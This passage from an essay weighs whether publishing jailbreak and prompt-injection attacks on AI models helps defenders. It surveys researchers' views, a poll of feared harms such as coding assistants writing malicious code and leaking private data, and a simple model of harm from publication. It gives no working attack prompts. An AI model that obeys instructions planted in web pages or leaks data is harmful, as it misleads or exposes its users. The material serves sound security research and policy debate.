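Publishing an attack can help defenders only if they learn something from it. In *Do not write that jailbreak paper*, a blog post presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025, Rando doubts that most new jailbreaks teach them anything. He compares the field to ImageNet, the image-recognition contest in which teams competed for small gains in accuracy. A typical paper starts with a model already known to be vulnerable to some method, then reports that a variation succeeds 5 percent more often.

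Rando thinks a worthwhile attack paper should break a defence claimed to be robust, reveal a new kind of weakness, or examine a new kind of product. He thinks showing that a small change gets an old attack past a patch contributes very little, because researchers already know that such patches leave the underlying weakness in place. He says colleagues have objected that even minor papers bring people into the field and build knowledge that may lead to a breakthrough. He largely agrees, but would rather people worked on more promising problems.

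By his standard, Brave's discovery that Perplexity's repair of Comet was incomplete would add little to science, but it was still useful to Comet users who had their email open. *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, by Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), accepts both exposing real security flaws and advancing scientific understanding as reasons to study attacks, and asks each paper to make clear which one it serves. In their view, a demonstration without precise measurements can be worthwhile if the potential harm is clear and immediate. A paper that aims at understanding should choose a narrow problem on which other researchers can measure progress.

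Prompt injection makes such measurement difficult. Rando and colleagues point out that no test can cover everything an attacker might write, and that people often find better attacks than automated searches do. A realistic test also needs a realistic agent with working tools, which is expensive to build. Vendors update their products without saying what changed, so a success rate from one month may be impossible to reproduce the next. Newer models seem harder to attack on average, but Rando and colleagues argue that the worst case has barely improved.

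Sander Schulhoff, who organised HackAPrompt, a contest that collected more than 600,000 attack prompts, goes further. In *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit*, he now calls research on new attacks "almost entirely useless" because every model can be broken. As he puts it, "you can patch a bug, but you can't patch a brain." He makes an exception for AI developers who need to know the worst their models can do. He advises other companies to test the connections between a model and their software, where somebody may have granted too much access. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) similarly complain in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* that testers concentrate on the model and neglect the system around it.

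Schulhoff tells companies not to worry about attacks on a chatbot that has no access to tools or private data, since a user who wants forbidden content can get it elsewhere. This argument applies to jailbreaks but not to instructions planted in web pages, which can give bad answers to users who never asked for them.

High success rates can mislead in other ways. *How (not) to hack AI?*, a talk at a 2025 workshop, attributes some of them to newer models' tendency to avoid judgmental refusals. A test that expects such a refusal may count a harmless reply as a successful attack. Published prompts are also used to test defences, and Nasr and colleagues showed that a fixed list of them can make a weak defence look strong. A public library of prompts can still expose a defence that fails even against old attacks.

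### Which attacks researchers feared

Even if one more prompt teaches little about models, it may be worth publishing if it warns people about a serious harm. In *ICLR 2025 Prompt Injection Poll*, Jagielski (2025) asked 22 people, mostly researchers at universities and AI companies, to name the worst result of prompt injection they expected that year. They could give more than one answer.

| Expected result | People |
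|---|---|
| An AI coding assistant writes malicious code | 12 |
| An assistant leaks private data | 11 |
| Injected text influences opinions or decisions | 5 |
| An agent with control over money loses it | 3 |
| An attack on self-driving cars | 1 |

The third row covers most attacks on search chatbots. Jagielski's example is a seller who gets a chatbot to recommend a coffee machine. He first objected that this was far from the worst thing that could happen. The people who chose it replied that it would happen everywhere and could affect political opinions and life decisions as well as purchases. One of them, John Kirchenbauer, argued that influence is harder to measure and stop than more eye-catching threats. If he is right, researchers who look for a clear success rate will tend to study other threats.

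Several people expected little harm. Rando thought criminals had easier and more profitable methods, because prompt injection is slow and gives an attacker little feedback about what works. Yiming Zhang guessed that the damage would total less than $10 million by the end of 2025. The poll was informal, small and limited to people Jagielski met at one conference, so it is better evidence of what specialists thought than of the risk. Still, if Rando is right that other crimes pay better, a published prompt may attract few new attackers.

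### A simple model of the harm

A formula helps show where these writers differ, though none of them uses one. If each attacker makes one attempt, the harm is the number of attackers multiplied by the success rate and the average loss per success. To illustrate with invented numbers, 50 attackers with a 10 percent success rate and an average loss of £100 would cause £500 of harm.

Publication can change all three quantities. Let *u* be the number by which it multiplies the attackers, *d* the fraction by which it cuts their success rate, and *m* the fraction by which it cuts the loss from each success. The new harm is the old harm multiplied by

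*u*(1 − *d*)(1 − *m*).

Publication reduces harm only if this product is below 1. If publication doubles the number of attackers and produces no defence, *u* is 2 and the other two variables are 0, so the harm doubles from £500 to £1,000. If it also leads the vendor to train the model better, which cuts the success rate by a fifth, and persuades customers to limit what their assistants can reach, which halves the loss, the product is 2 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.8. The harm then falls to £400, despite the doubling of attackers.

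| Author | Effect on attackers (*u*) | Effect on success rate (*d*) | Effect on loss (*m*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cox | Large | Almost none | Comes from monitoring, which needs no published prompts |
| Miessler | Small, since they already know | Substantial | Some, through other controls |
| Bargury | Not discussed | Almost none from blocking a prompt | Substantial, if customers see the risk |
| Schulhoff | Not discussed | Almost none from another attack on a model | Comes from limiting access, which needs no new attacks |

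If Miessler's 50 percent defence were entirely due to publication, the number of attackers could double before the harm increased. With his 90 percent defence, it could grow tenfold. Cox and Bargury both put *d* near zero, which leaves *u*(1 − *m*). If publication doubles the number of attackers, it has to cut the average loss by more than half to reduce the harm. If it adds only a tenth to their number, a cut of just over 9 percent is enough. Cox and Bargury therefore disagree largely about whether attackers learn more from a published prompt than customers do.

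Shevlane and Dafoe's questions help estimate the values. A wide Goldilocks zone raises *u*, and a solution that spreads easily raises *d* or *m*. The values will also differ between attacks. A company can greatly reduce the loss from data theft by cutting off an assistant's access to email, but it has no equivalent fix for a biased recommendation.

### What the model leaves out

The result depends on what would have happened without publication. If a private report would also have led the vendor to cut the success rate by a fifth, that cut can't be credited to publication, and *d* is 0. The product in the second example is then 2 × 1 × 0.5 = 1, so publishing is no better or worse than reporting privately.

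An average also doesn't show who benefits. Lindstrom complained that with Metasploit, careful organisations became safer while the total risk rose. Suppose one user in ten reads about an attack and halves their own loss. The average loss falls by only 5 percent, so an increase of little more than 5 percent in the number of attackers would cancel the benefit. The readers would still be much safer than before, but everyone else would be slightly worse off.

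The three quantities also affect one another. New attackers who copy a prompt may be less skilled than the old ones, which would lower the average success rate even without any defence. A strong defence may discourage people from trying at all. Preamble's *Exploiting Along the Promptware Kill Chain* claims that vendors increasingly add well-known jailbreaks to their detection systems, which makes those prompts less useful to attackers. If so, some of the extra attackers would be using text that no longer works, at least until they learned to change it.

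The number of people able to use an attack may also keep growing after publication. In IBM's *When offensive security knowledge becomes AI training data*, Patrick Fussell, who runs simulated attacks for the company, argues that applying a published technique used to take skill, and that the delay gave defenders time. Now a model trained on the published description can help a beginner use it. He expects researchers to share more of their best work in private groups, which would protect the techniques for longer but make it harder for newcomers to learn and for vendors outside the groups to build defences.

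Publishing an attack can do more harm than good if defences are slow to arrive, even if it eventually lowers the monthly harm. Suppose the harm without publication is £500 a month. Publication immediately doubles the number of attackers, and the harm rises to £1,000 a month until defences arrive three months later and cut it to £400. By then publication has added £1,500 of harm, which takes another 15 months to make up at £100 a month. Publication therefore reduces total harm only if people are still using the product, and attackers are still using the method, a year and a half after publication.
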